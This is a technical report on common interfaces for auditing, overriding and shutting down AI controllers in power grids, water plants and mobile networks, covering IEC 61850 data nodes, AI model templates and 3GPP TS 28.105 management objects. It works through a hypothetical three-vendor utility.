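# Common interfaces for auditing, overriding and shutting down AI controllers in critical infrastructure

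## AI controllers in critical infrastructure and the case for a common interface

Critical infrastructure means the systems that a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, drinking water, gas and telecommunications. For decades, computers have run much of the equipment in these systems by following rules that engineers wrote. They open valves, trip breakers and hold voltages steady. Some operators now give part of this work to software whose behaviour comes from training on data. An *AI controller* is software of this kind that sets or changes the operation of physical equipment or a network. Its *learned component* is the part that training produced and retraining can change.

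Operators mostly buy AI control software, often from several companies, and each product tends to come with its own records, screens and off switch. A *common interface* would be a published set of data, commands and responses that every vendor's controller supports in the same way, so that an operator could inspect, override or stop any of them by the same method. The power sector has no such standard yet, though mobile-network standards bodies have made some progress towards one. How much a common interface would help depends on how these systems work today and where they use learned components.

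### The layers of control

*Operational technology* (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes, as distinct from office IT. Engineers usually describe OT with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. The version in the table below comes from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other security agencies. The last column gives the agencies' examples of AI at each level.

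| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, pumps, breakers | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance load or keep a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA and distributed control systems, operators' screens | Models that spot early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff |
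| 3: site-wide supervisory | Data archives, production management | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and agents, often working on exported data |

Industrial control systems pass measurements up from equipment to operators and commands back down. A pressure sensor feeds a programmable logic controller, a rugged computer that repeats one short program many times a second. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects readings from many such controllers and displays them in a control room. To increase the pressure, an operator raises the setpoint, or target value, and the local controller adjusts the pump until the reading matches.

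A learned component can be placed at almost any level of the control hierarchy, and its placement determines what stopping it involves. Shutting down a model that only adjusts setpoints from level 2 leaves the ordinary controller below it in place, but if the model runs inside the local controller, something else has to take over the pump.

### Advising and acting

Most of the uses in the agencies' table are advisory. For example, a model flags a failing bearing and a person sends for a mechanic. Some plants already use AI for much more than advice.

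K-water, South Korea's state water company, lets learned models run water treatment. According to K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant*, sensors measure water quantity and quality, the SCADA system collects the readings, a model trained on about three years of data calculates control values, and the AI operates the equipment. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) adds that the calculation repeats every one to five minutes and covers eight processes, including inlet valves, coagulant, chlorine, filters and ozone. For chemical dosing, the software sorts the incoming water into one of ten types, such as heavy rain, high turbidity or excess algae, then predicts the right dose and applies it. Staff used to set doses from laboratory tests and reference tables, and needed more than half an hour to respond to a sudden change in the water.

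Shin counts 43 plants in the programme. The figures for its benefits come from K-water itself, and the saving in chemicals at the first site, Hwaseong, was a modest 4%. Some outside evidence supports the claim that AI operates the equipment at Hwaseong. Leaders of the American Water Works Association (AWWA) toured the plant, and AWWA describes AI controlling its inlet valves, dosing and filtration.

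In a second case, Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese automation company, announced that several of its AI agents now directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator of the plant by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error against a score. It introduced them in three phases and connected them to its existing control system so that the plant's safety functions would still apply. It reports early results of 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the solvent that captures the gas) and far less manual intervention by operators. However, CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

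In electricity control rooms, AI still advises staff more often than it controls equipment. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes a pilot at California's grid operator in which AI finds the few relevant passages among hundreds of operating procedures when staff evaluate an outage, but does not operate any equipment.

The large model used on Shenzhen's grid, Lingxi, is harder to classify. *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026), in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, covers its first year. The city's distribution control room receives between 20,000 and 30,000 alarm signals a day. Lingxi filters them and suggests responses, and the number of signals that a dispatcher has to watch has fallen from about 750 a day to under 50. It also checks switching tickets, the written sequences for opening and closing equipment, in ten-odd seconds instead of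 half an hour. The suggestions and ticket checks seem advisory, but the filter is less clearly so, because nobody in the control room sees a signal that it wrongly discards. In 2026 Lingxi also joined the grid's "self-healing" function, which restores power after a fault in an average of 1.5 minutes, and its load forecasts can trigger an immediate call on pooled car chargers, air conditioners and batteries.

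Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, offer a clearer test than the product label. They distinguish four kinds of oversight, from full automation to a human who sets only goals and limits. They treat as crucial the boundary between a human *in* the loop, who must approve an action before the system proceeds, and a human *on* the loop, who may interrupt a system that proceeds by itself. K-water's dosing almost has to have a human on the loop, because if each of eight processes recalculates every five minutes, one plant produces 96 results an hour, too many for an operator to review carefully one by one. Oversight of such software therefore consists mostly of the means of interrupting it.

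Nobody has a reliable count of how many utilities are in this position. New York's utility regulator voted on 17 September 2026 to make utilities report on their AI twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). Officials called it one of the first efforts of its kind in the country. The next month, Connecticut's attorney general petitioned for a similar review, seeking details of each system, the level of human oversight and the outside vendors involved, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

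### A hypothetical utility with three vendors

K-water and Aramco largely avoid the problem that a common interface is meant to solve. At Aramco's Fadhili plant, one company supplied both the AI and the control system underneath it. For K-water's Hwaseong plant, Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant* describes a consortium of 16 small companies under one lead contractor, BizData, which worked on the automatic dosing and the energy management. A utility that buys from unrelated vendors over ten years has no such lead contractor.

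So take a hypothetical utility, invented for illustration, with three suppliers:

- Vendor A's AI runs a 300 MW battery fleet and schedules when it charges and discharges.
- Vendor B's AI controls voltage on 40 feeders, the lines that carry power from substations to homes and businesses.
- Vendor C's language-model agent proposes switching steps, such as which breakers to open, and in what order, to isolate a fault.

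A person approves and carries out each step that vendor C's agent proposes, so the agent is not strictly an AI controller. The example includes it because a dispatcher who acts on its proposals needs to know what the other two systems are doing.

Vendor A's product has close counterparts on the market. Tesla's *Autobidder* uses forecasts of prices, load and generation to bid battery capacity into wholesale markets and dispatch it. Fluence's competing product submits bids directly to the operator of Australia's electricity market, where prices change every five minutes, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Fluence to use Mosaic technology for 3.6GWh of Akaysha BESS in Australia*.

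Vendor B's controller is closer to research. *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution* (2026) describes a controller that adjusts how strongly it reacts to voltage errors as conditions change. Over 30 simulated days using data from a digital twin of a Californian distribution grid, it cut voltage deviations by about 31% compared with a controller whose response stayed fixed.

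Shenzhen's ticket checking is the closest example to vendor C's agent. Zhu Jizhong's group at South China University of Technology has also proposed a framework for similar grid agents. *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架* (朱, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, describes the proposal. The group would introduce agents in three stages under continuous human supervision, and it considers plug-and-play interoperability one of the foundations of the long-term plan.

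Suppose voltage on several feeders starts to swing one evening. The price of power has jumped, so vendor A's software discharges the batteries, which raises local voltage. Vendor B's software lowers it again. When the price falls, the batteries stop discharging, and the voltage sags before vendor B's software has adjusted. Meanwhile, vendor C's agent, using data that is two minutes old, proposes moving customers to a neighbouring feeder. All three products may be working as their makers intended.

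The dispatcher wants to find out what each system did and when, then pause one of them to see whether the swinging stops. Vendor A's log is stored in a cloud service and records five-minute market intervals. Vendor B's is spread over 40 devices that keep local time, and vendor C's is a text transcript. To pause the batteries, the dispatcher has to log in to vendor A's website. To take over the voltage, the dispatcher has to set 40 controllers to manual, one after another. A trained person could do all of this under calm conditions, but at night, with alarms sounding, the differences between the systems add minutes of delay and make mistakes more likely.

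Some evidence suggests that automated actions harm a grid when other people cannot interpret them. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations in which researchers gave AI to a growing number of grid operators. Overall performance began to decline because the operators without AI could not make sense of the others' unexpected actions and struggled to respond. The simulations modeled separate operators rather than several products in one control room, so the result applies only loosely here, although the mechanism is much the same.

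### What the interface would fix and what it would leave alone

A common interface for this utility would need four parts. The first is a *data model*, an agreed list of named data items with fixed meanings, so that "active power" has the same unit and sign in every product. The second is an *audit record*, a time-stamped entry showing what a controller received, decided and did, under which model version and on whose authority. The third is *override*, which lets a person or a higher-level system replace or limit the controller's decisions while the controller keeps running. The fourth is *shutdown*, which passes control from the AI controller to a *fallback controller*, a simpler automatic or manual control. Shutdown in this sense need not stop the plant, and the fallback controller must still hold the feeders' voltage once vendor B's software is no longer in control.

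Vendors would still choose nearly everything else, including the type of model, training data, forecasting method, bidding strategy and the design of their own screens. The standard would not ensure that a controller performs well, since Vendor A's software could conform fully and still lose money every day.

One argument for a common interface is that it reduces the number of connections a utility needs. Connecting AI products from three vendors to four of the utility's systems (say SCADA, the data archive, security monitoring and the training simulator) takes 3 × 4 = 12 separate connections. With a common interface, each product and each system needs only one, which makes 3 + 4 = 7. With ten vendors the figures are 40 and 14. The dispatcher's bad evening is a better reason for a common interface than this saving, which is modest for three vendors. I would be surprised if any standards committee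 acted on the saving alone.

Some operators can already stop an AI controller without a common interface. If the AI works by changing setpoints in the plant's own control system, as at Fadhili, staff can put the loop in manual and ignore the AI. This works less well for a product like vendor A's, whose software commands the batteries directly. Manual mode also doesn't give the dispatcher any record of which model version was running or what it was responding to.

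A harder objection to answer is that a common interface could help attackers. They would have to learn only one method for stopping controllers, and a stolen credential that now halts one vendor's batteries might halt every vendor's. The interface therefore needs strict rules about who may issue which command.

### What nine security agencies ask for

Agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued the December 2025 guidance. They do not propose a common interface, but much of what they ask owners and operators to obtain would be part of one.

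They want operators to keep an inventory of AI components and to log their inputs and outputs. The logs should let investigators trace the AI's decisions and should identify the AI separately from ordinary machine and user accounts. An engineer at the hypothetical utility could then distinguish a battery command sent by vendor A's AI from one typed by a dispatcher. Contracts should specify when AI features can be switched on or off, "with control given to the operator". Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control, and operators should set thresholds for reverting, such as a minimum level of performance or safety for the AI's outputs. Incident plans should cover how to bypass or replace the AI.

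CISA and its partners advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice. They say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They also prefer designs that push data out of the OT network to the AI without giving it standing access back in. This approach suits vendor C's agent well but fits vendors A and B poorly, because a controller has to send commands to equipment. Some operators, such as K-water, have already accepted the trade-off of giving AI that access.

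The guidance is voluntary and specifies no log format or command for disabling a feature. Each owner has to negotiate these with each vendor, so two utilities that follow the advice could have incompatible logs and different ways to stop the same kind of battery. The agencies list proprietary protocols, varied data formats and a "multitude of suppliers" among the difficulties of bringing AI into OT, and they warn that poor interoperability can make recovery harder.

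Existing AI standards offer little help with this. The agencies find that current international technical standards for AI are broadly aimed at IT environments, and they list the lack of standards for operational technology as a compliance problem. The three documents they recommend, all from the European standards body ETSI, cover cybersecurity: a general guide, a set of baseline requirements and a report on the data supply chain.

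## How a controller describes itself in power system data models

The dispatcher with three vendors' products has three sets of records and no common vocabulary for reading them. Conventional grid equipment has had a shared vocabulary since 2003 in IEC 61850, a series of standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for communication between the computerised devices that protect, measure and control a power system. Thousands of substations worldwide use it, as Apostolov notes in *Data Sources for AI applications*. An AI controller could use the same vocabulary to describe itself, but the standards do not yet have terms for some of what an operator would want to know about it.

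### Devices, nodes, objects and attributes

IEC 61850 describes equipment as a tree with four levels. At the top, a *logical device* groups related *logical nodes*, such as all those that serve one feeder. The logical node is the basic unit, which IEC's official overview of the series, *Communication networks and systems for power utility automation* (2026), defines as the "smallest part of a function that exchanges data". A circuit breaker is one node and a voltage measurement is another. Each node contains *data objects*, such as the breaker's position, and each data object has *attributes*: the value, a time stamp and a quality mark of good, questionable or invalid.

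The address of a breaker's position might be `Feeder7/XCBR1.Pos.stVal`. Feeder7 is the logical device, XCBR1 is its first circuit-breaker node, Pos is the position and stVal is the current value, which can be on, off, intermediate (still moving) or bad. Node names have four letters, and the first gives the group: X for switchgear, P for protection, M for measurement, A for automatic control. An engineer who has never seen this make of breaker can still find its position.

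The vocabulary is large. NettedAutomation (2012), a training and consulting firm, counted 160 kinds of node with about 900 data objects for substations, and another 129 kinds of node for hydropower, wind and small-scale generation. But most data objects and attributes are optional, so two breakers that both follow the standard may report very different amounts of data.

Engineers complete the description with a configuration file written in the System Configuration description Language (SCL), a form of XML. The file lists the nodes in each device and the data that each device sends to others. IEC's *Communication networks and systems for power utility automation* (2025) extends the language so that engineers can specify functions, and the flow of data between them, before choosing any hardware. The hypothetical utility could use this extension to put its data requirements for voltage control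 into a tender before it picked vendor B, but only for data that the standard names.

### Meaning separate from protocol

"Pos" has the same meaning on any network. IEC defines the operations (read a value, report a change, send a command, transfer a file) in the abstract, and separate parts of the series map them onto real protocols. IEC's *Communication networks and systems for power utility automation* (2021), a guide to applying the models, favors an older industrial messaging protocol called MMS inside substations and suggests that web technology may suit links outside them.

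Because of this separation, a committee that added an item for an AI controller's "model version" would have to define it only once, and the item would be available over every protocol in the series, including any that IEC adds later.

### A tap-changer controller, item by item

A tap changer raises or lowers voltage by changing the ratio of a transformer's windings. Its automatic controller has its own node, ATCC, and uses fixed rules to do part of what vendor B's software does with learned rules. Standards Malaysia's *Communication networks and systems for power utility automation* (2013), the Malaysian adoption of part 7-4 of the series, lists the node's contents.

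CtlV is the measured voltage. BndCtr and BndWid set the centre and width of the permitted band, and CtlDlTmms sets how long the controller waits before it acts. With a centre of 120 V, a width of 3 V and a delay of 30 seconds, the controller does not move the tap while the voltage is between 118.5 V and 121.5 V. If the voltage rises to 122 V and stays there for 30 seconds, the controller orders one step down. Auto switches between automatic and manual operation, and TapChg lets an operator move the tap by hand. Anyone who reads these values can predict what the controller will do next.

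Four more items come from a template that nearly all nodes share:

- **NamPlt**, the nameplate, identifies the maker and the software and configuration revisions.
- **Health** is green (normal), yellow (minor problems, still safe to operate) or red (unable to operate).
- **Mod** is the mode that an operator selects.
- **Beh** is the behaviour actually in force, which nobody can set directly.

Mod and Beh can differ because the logical device has a mode too. If an operator leaves the tap-changer node on but switches the whole device to test, the node's behaviour becomes test. If the device is off, every node in it is off.

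The mode has five possible values:

| Value | Mode | Does the function run? | Does its output reach the equipment? | Commands it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | Yes | Yes | Normal |
| 2 | Blocked ("on-blocked" in the 2010 text) | Yes | No | None |
| 3 | Test | Yes | Yes | Test only |
| 4 | Test/blocked | Yes | No | Test only |
| 5 | Off | No | No | None |

The last column covers only commands that operate the equipment. Mod itself stays accessible in every mode, so that an operator can switch the function back on. A function in "test" mode can still move real equipment, so an engineer who wants a harmless trial needs "test/blocked".

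The meaning of "blocked" is not entirely clear. Members of the IEC 61850 users' group discussed it in a thread that a task force took up in October 2023. According to Gray, in *Behaviour of output contacts when LN is in blocked mode*, one member argued that blocking should freeze each output in its present state, since the standard cannot specify which state of a contact is the inactive one. The group was close to agreeing that a block should not interrupt a command already under way. It left open whether blocking should hold an analogue setpoint at its last value or move it to a known one. The choice would matter for vendor A's batteries, because if the software had just ordered 300 MW of discharge, holding the last value would keep them discharging at that rate.

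Products differ in how far they allow remote changes of mode. The manual for ABB's SAM600, a unit that connects substation equipment to the network, describes remote commands for only two modes, on and blocked. By default, the unit rejects all remote mode changes.

### Fitting an AI controller into the model

Much of the template would suit an AI controller unchanged. Blocked mode is especially useful because it lets engineers run a new model on live data without carrying out its decisions, and compare those decisions with what the existing controller did. The standard's FLIM node caps the output of a control function. A utility could use it to hold vendor A's software to 200 MW during a heatwave, even if the model's output would otherwise be higher.

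Two of the existing rules would need tightening, though. Mod is compulsory only for the node that represents the top-level logical device, so a vendor could supply an AI node with no mode switch of its own. An operator who wanted to turn that node off would then have to switch off everything that shared its logical device. The rule on blocking also leaves a gap. A blocked function stops driving wired outputs but continues to publish data marked as "operator blocked", and the receiving device is supposed to take no action on that data. If vendor A's software sends its setpoints as published data, the block works only if the batteries' own controllers follow this rule.

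The larger gap is in describing the learned component. Apostolov lists a dozen kinds of substation data that could feed AI applications, from raw samples to fault records. That makes the standard a good source of input for AI, but the nodes for automatic control have little to say about a model itself:

| What an operator would want to know | Nearest existing item | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
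| Model version and hash | Software revision in NamPlt | Retraining can change the model while the software stays the same |
| Training-data cut-off | None | All of it |
| Permitted operating range | Output limits in FLIM | Limits on the conditions in which the model may be used |
| Confidence | Quality mark, Health | Any rating of the decision, as opposed to the data or the device |
| Current objective | Setpoints such as BndCtr | A name for goals that are not a single target value |
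| Fallback in force | Auto, Beh | Which fallback controller has taken over |
| Time of last update | Time stamps on individual values | When the running model replaced the previous one |

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing a single number in a model changes its hash, so a utility can compare hashes to check that the model in service is the one it tested. The version is not enough for this check because it is only a name that the vendor chose.

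Under IEC's 2021 guide, each function can handle doubtful inputs in its own way, and it may mark its output "good" even when an input was worse than good. This is sensible for a function with a backup sensor. In an AI controller, it means that a "good" setpoint can come from a model working with partly bad data, so the quality mark is not a measure of confidence in the setpoint.

The same guide warns that equipment from different vendors may not work together if the vendors have not agreed on what happens after a power cut, including which data a device stores and which it loses. For an AI controller, there is also the question of whether it restarts with its latest model or the one installed at the factory.

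### A sketch of a node for vendor A's batteries

The table below is the author's sketch of a node that would fill these gaps. No standard contains it. In the name AMLC, A stands for automatic control and MLC for "machine-learned controller".

| Data object | Meaning | Example value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mod | Mode selected by the operator | On | Existing |
| Beh | Behaviour in force | On | Existing |
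| Health | Condition of hardware and software | Green | Existing |
| NamPlt | Maker and software revision | Vendor A, 8.2 | Existing |
| MdlVer | Version of the learned component | 2026-11b | New |
| MdlHash | Fingerprint of the model file | 9f3c…07e1 | New |
| MdlUpdTm | When this model took over | 12 Nov 2026, 02:10 UTC | New |
| TrnDatEnd | Date of the latest training data | 30 June 2026 | New |
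| RngRef | Document that lists the permitted conditions | BAT-RANGE-4 | New |
| InRng | Whether current inputs meet those conditions | True | New |
| Obj | Current objective, from a fixed list | Market revenue | New |
| Conf | Confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.90 | New |
| ConfMth | Method used to compute Conf | Model agreement | New |
| FbkAct | Fallback controller in force | None | New |

The sketch would make every item compulsory except Conf and ConfMth. The 2010 text leaves the buyer and seller to negotiate how much optional information to include, so if the other items were optional, the utility would again have to bargain with each vendor.

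On the evening when the voltage swings, the dispatcher could quickly see from this node that the batteries are being run for market revenue, which explains why they discharged when the price jumped. The dispatcher would also see that no fallback has taken over and that the model has been in service since 12 November, so a faulty update the night before is not the cause. If vendor B's 40 controllers had the same node, the dispatcher could also compare their hashes and spot a feeder that had missed an update.

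None of the values would reveal the problem, because both products could report good health and high confidence and stay within their permitted ranges while counteracting each other. The node helps the dispatcher narrow the search, but the dispatcher still has to pause one product.

Some of the items also depend on trust. Vendor A runs its software in the cloud and computes the hash itself, so the utility has to trust the result. A simple version of InRng could also be misleading, because it would check each input separately against its own limits. It would report "true" on a freezing evening with record prices even if the training data had included cold evenings and record prices but never both at once.

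Vendors can publish such a node without waiting for a committee, because IEC 61850 allows private extensions that follow its naming rules and identify the *name space*, the document that defines the new names. SEL, an American maker of protective relays, already has a private extension in its demand metering node, MDST, which combines the standard Beh and NamPlt with company items for demand currents, marked with an E. Private extensions would let vendors try out an AI node in the field, but if three vendors each published one, the dispatcher would have to work with three different vocabularies.

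A vendor could also take a worse shortcut and put its confidence value in one of the standard's generic nodes, which include items such as "general indication". The value would then reach the control room without a standard name to identify it.

### The Common Information Model, OPC UA and the Asset Administration Shell

Control centres mostly use a different data model, the Common Information Model (CIM), which comes from the same IEC committee. It describes which lines, transformers and generators exist across the whole network and how they connect. Grid operators use it to exchange network models with one another and between their own planning, operations and market software. CIM could show which feeders vendor A's batteries supply, while IEC 61850 would show what the battery controller is doing. The dispatcher needs both models to connect a price jump with a voltage swing on a particular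 street.

Factories and process plants often use OPC UA, a standard for exchanging data between machines and software. Like IEC 61850, it lets a machine present typed objects that other software can browse. OPC UA can also carry the *Asset Administration Shell*, a standard digital description of a piece of equipment. Under IEC's *Asset Administration Shell for Industrial Applications*, each shell lists *submodels*, one for each aspect of the equipment, and published templates fix what a submodel contains. OPC Foundation's *OPC UA ObjectTypes* translates the shell into OPC UA objects but leaves the shell's security elements for a later revision.

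The Asset Administration Shell is ahead of IEC 61850 on AI. In February 2025, the Industrial Digital Twin Association, a German industry body, published three templates for AI models. *Artificial Intelligence Dataset* (2025) covers training data. *Artificial Intelligence Model Nameplate* (2025) covers the trained model, including its inputs, outputs, kind of learning, training results and a link to the dataset. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment* (2025) covers the model in use, including its live confidence, running time, three measures of drift (in the data, in the relationships the model learned, and in its performance) and a link to a risk assessment under the EU's AI Act.

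A power systems committee could borrow much from these templates but would have to fill some gaps. The Version field in the model nameplate gives the version of the nameplate, not of the model. A separate field gives the path to the model file, which in IDTA's example is a folder on a Windows desktop. The template has no hash, so anyone could replace the file without changing the nameplate. It also has no field for the permitted operating range, and the deployment template has none for the current objective or the fallback in force. These omissions make sense because the templates are meant for documenting models and helping engineers install and reuse them, not for supervising a controller that can discharge 300 MW.

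### What the 2026 changes make easier

Part 7-4, which contains the nodes described above, is now being divided. Gray (2026), co-convener of the working group responsible, describes the plan in *IEC 61850*. A slimmer part 7-4 keeps the core, including the abstract nodes from which others inherit. The rest moves into six new parts for common nodes, primary equipment, instrument transformers, substation automation (including ATCC), protection, and power quality and metering. Each part can then have its own release cycle. Gray stresses that the split makes no technical changes.

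None of the seven drafts concerns AI. National committees finished voting on them on 8 May 2026, according to the trade publication Digital Substation (2026), and the IEC committee was to work through the results and comments next.

The split would help an AI extension only modestly. It would let a group of experts revise an AI part every couple of years, as such a fast-changing subject requires, without reopening the nodes for breakers and relays. But the old structure also allowed a separate AI part, since hydropower and small-scale generation had their own parts long before 2026. Deciding where to put the new items is harder. Vendor A's batteries belong with small-scale generation and vendor B's voltage control with substation automation, and if each part defined its own "model version", the definitions could diverge. Having both inherit from an abstract node in the core would avoid that,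 but it would also tie the AI items to the part that IEC hopes to revise least often.

The other change concerns protocols. On 4 September 2026, IEC circulated a committee draft of part 8-3, which maps the standard's operations onto common web technology. WebSocket keeps a two-way connection open, JSON represents the data as text, and a formal schema fixes the structure of each message (Digital Substation, 2026). The data model does not change. The draft draws on an open-source trial by Netbeheer Nederland, the association of Dutch grid operators, so developers can already experiment with the approach. National committees had until 30 October to comment, and details may still change.

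This draft could matter more for AI products than the split does. Companies that build forecasting and trading software know web tools far better than substation protocols, and vendor A might reasonably object to adding MMS to a cloud service just to report its model version. A standard web mapping would weaken that objection and spare each vendor from inventing its own web interface for IEC 61850 data. The draft adds no AI-specific items, so for now vendor A could use it to report the service's mode and health but not its training-data cut-off.

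### The same name for different numbers

Even if IEC adopted every item in the sketch, vendors could still compute the same item in different ways. Confidence is the clearest example. IDTA's template defines it only as "Live confidence" and stores it as free text, so one vendor could write "0.9", another "90%" and a third "high", and all three would fit the template.

Every item in the template has a permanent identifier, either a code from an industry dictionary or a web-style address, so that software can recognise it regardless of language. Two of these identifiers appear to have been swapped in IDTA's published table. The identifier for the average confidence ends in "TimeIntervall", and the one for the time interval ends in "AverageConfidence". A program that relied on the wording of the identifiers would display the wrong item.

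A stricter format would fix the free text but not the deeper problem. Suppose that all three of the hypothetical utility's vendors report 0.90:

- Vendor A runs ten models, and nine of them agree that the batteries should discharge.
- Vendor B estimates a 90% chance that voltage will stay within its band for the next five minutes.
- Vendor C asks its language model how sure it is, and the model answers 0.90.

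The utility wants to follow the advice of CISA and its partners by setting a threshold for reverting to conventional control. It picks 0.80 for all three, but that number has an unrelated meaning for each. If the utility later replaced vendor A's software with a competitor's, it would have to work out a new threshold. IEC's overview distinguishes *interoperability*, where devices can exchange information and use it correctly, from *interchangeability*, where one maker's device can replace another's with no changes elsewhere. Confidence values could easily provide a form of interoperability without interchangeability.

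IEC 61850 already has this difficulty with simpler quantities. The precise meaning of yellow health is "a local issue" in the standard, as is the method for calculating the angle between two voltages. For statistical values, the standard requires an item called ClcMth that records the calculation method, because an ordinary supply can correctly be described as 230 V (its effective, or r.m.s., value) or about 325 V (its peak). ConfMth in the sketch is modelled on ClcMth. It would show the dispatcher that two confidence values are not comparable, but it could not be used to convert one into the other, whereas the two voltages are related by a factor of √2.

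An engineer can also check voltage with a meter, whereas confidence can only be checked against a long run of outcomes. If vendor B reports 0.90 on 1,000 occasions and the voltage stays within its band on about 900 of them, the number is *calibrated*, meaning it matches how often the prediction comes true. If the voltage stays within its band on only 700, the controller is overconfident and a threshold of 0.80 offers little protection. This test works because vendor B's figure refers to a definite event. Vendor A's figure refers to a decision, "the batteries should discharge", so it can't be tested until the standard defines what makes that decision right, such as profit, battery wear or the effect on the feeder.

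A committee could require every vendor to report the probability of a named event over a fixed period, such as voltage staying within limits for the next 15 minutes. The numbers would be comparable among voltage controllers but useless for battery trading, so each type of controller would need its own definition. For many purposes, it might be simpler and more useful to report the controller's average forecast error over the past day, in volts or megawatts, which the utility could recalculate from its own measurements.

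## How mobile networks manage AI functions from different vendors

Mobile networks already have a published standard, TS 28.105, for much of what power systems lack. It comes from the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), in which seven standards bodies from Asia, Europe and North America write the technical rules for 4G and 5G. According to *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025), Release 17 introduced services for installing models, controlling their deployment, monitoring their performance and handling alarms, and Release 18 extended 3GPP's work on AI to the radio link. The Release 19 text, ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025), covers models from training and testing to daily use.

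### Producers and consumers

A mobile operator runs thousands of base stations, each serving one or more *cells*, or areas of coverage. The standard lists three kinds of AI. Energy-saving AI puts cells to sleep when few people are using them. Load-balancing AI moves phones from crowded cells to quieter ones. Mobility AI decides when a moving phone should switch from one cell to the next, which is called *handover*. All three can be AI controllers, since they change how the network runs. The standard also covers software that analyses the network or locates phones, much of which only provides advice.

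3GPP calls the two sides of the interface the *producer* and the *consumer*. The producer is the software that offers the management service, such as an off switch for the AI, and it would typically come from the same vendor as the AI. The consumer is the user of the service, such as the operator or its central management system.

An AI model can be trained in one part of the network and run in another. *AI/ML Management* (Al-Kanani and Yao, 2025), a presentation by engineers at NEC and Intel, shows four arrangements. A vendor can train and run the model in the same place, which can be the management system, the base station or the core network that routes traffic. It can also train the model in the management system and run it in the base station. The operator works with the same kinds of objects in all four arrangements.

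### The standard's objects

The standard represents everything it manages as an object with named fields. Five of these objects matter most to an operator who wants to inspect or stop an AI:

| Object | What the operator can read | What the operator can change |
|---|---|---|
| MLModel | Identifier, version, task, capabilities | Expected context of use |
| AIMLInferenceFunction | Whether the AI is on, which models it uses | On or off; optionally, where and when it runs |
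| AIMLInferenceReport | Past outputs, their times and the model behind them | Nothing |
| MLUpdateRequest | Progress of an update | Optionally, version wanted, minimum gain, deadline, cancel, suspend |
| MLUpdateReport | Which models changed and what they can now do | Nothing |

The **model** object contains some of the items that IEC 61850 has no name for. A producer has to be able to report what a model controls, which settings it changes and which network measurements it tries to improve. The list of measurements is close to a statement of the AI's objective. The object has a version, but it still lacks a hash and a cut-off date for the training data. Its "contexts" for training, expected use and actual use only point to data sources and to the parts of the network that use the model, so a vendor has no standard field for stating that a model suits, say, suburbs but not motorways.

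The **inference function** is the software that runs a trained model on new data to get an output, a process called *inference*. The operator can set its activationStatus field to one of two values, ACTIVATED or DEACTIVATED. The field has no equivalent of IEC 61850's "blocked" mode, in which a function keeps running but its outputs don't reach the equipment.

3GPP distinguishes requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"), and its provisions for switching off AI functions include both. Every inference function object must have an activationStatus field that the operator can write to. But under the clause on activation, a producer only "should" let an authorised consumer switch an inference function on and off, so a vendor that left this out would apparently not be breaking a requirement.

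An optional field sets the **scope** of activation as an ordered list of either named network elements (such as cells), time windows or geographic areas. The AI starts with the first item and spreads to the next as long as the operator's policy allows, so an operator could try out a new product in one suburb before the rest of the city. Huawei's *Rel-19 CR TS 28.105 Fix wrong attribute type and clarify scope* (2025) points out that the Release 19 text assigns this field the wrong data type. One clause treats the field as a plain scope and another as a whole policy with thresholds attached, so two vendors could both follow the published text and still send messages that each other's software rejects.

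**Performance reporting** uses a score from 0 to 100 and the name of the metric, such as accuracy. A separate confidence score, also from 0 to 100, is optional. 3GPP does not define how to calculate confidence, so vendors' scores remain hard to compare. Producers must also let the operator send feedback on an output and find out what actions followed from it. Knowing the actions is useful because the system that receives an output may not carry it out, for example if its confidence in the output is low or if the action would clash with another.

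When requesting an **update**, the operator can ask for a particular version or set a minimum gain in performance. If the minimum gain is 5 and the current model scores 80, the producer must not apply a new model that scores 84. Some producers load new models without being asked, and the operator can limit this with a policy that sets performance thresholds and permitted times. The producer need not tell the operator how it carried out a requested update, which might involve retraining the model, downloading new software or fetching a file of new parameters.

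### Switching off an energy-saving AI in one city

Suppose an operator uses vendor D's energy-saving AI across a region, and customers in one city complain of weak coverage after midnight. The operator wants to stop the AI in that city and see what it has been doing.

1. The operator's management system reads the list of inference functions and picks out those whose models have the task name for energy saving, `NG_RAN_NETWORK_ENERGY_SAVING`. In this example the AI runs inside the base stations, and the city's 80 stations have one inference function each.
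2. It sends each function an HTTP PATCH request, the usual web method for changing part of a record, that sets activationStatus to DEACTIVATED.
3. It reads the field back to confirm the change.
4. It sends a GET request, the usual method for reading a record, to fetch each function's inference report.

The 80 requests all have the same format, so a short script can send them. The same script should still work if half of the stations came from another vendor that followed the standard, whereas the dispatcher at the hypothetical utility had no single script to use.

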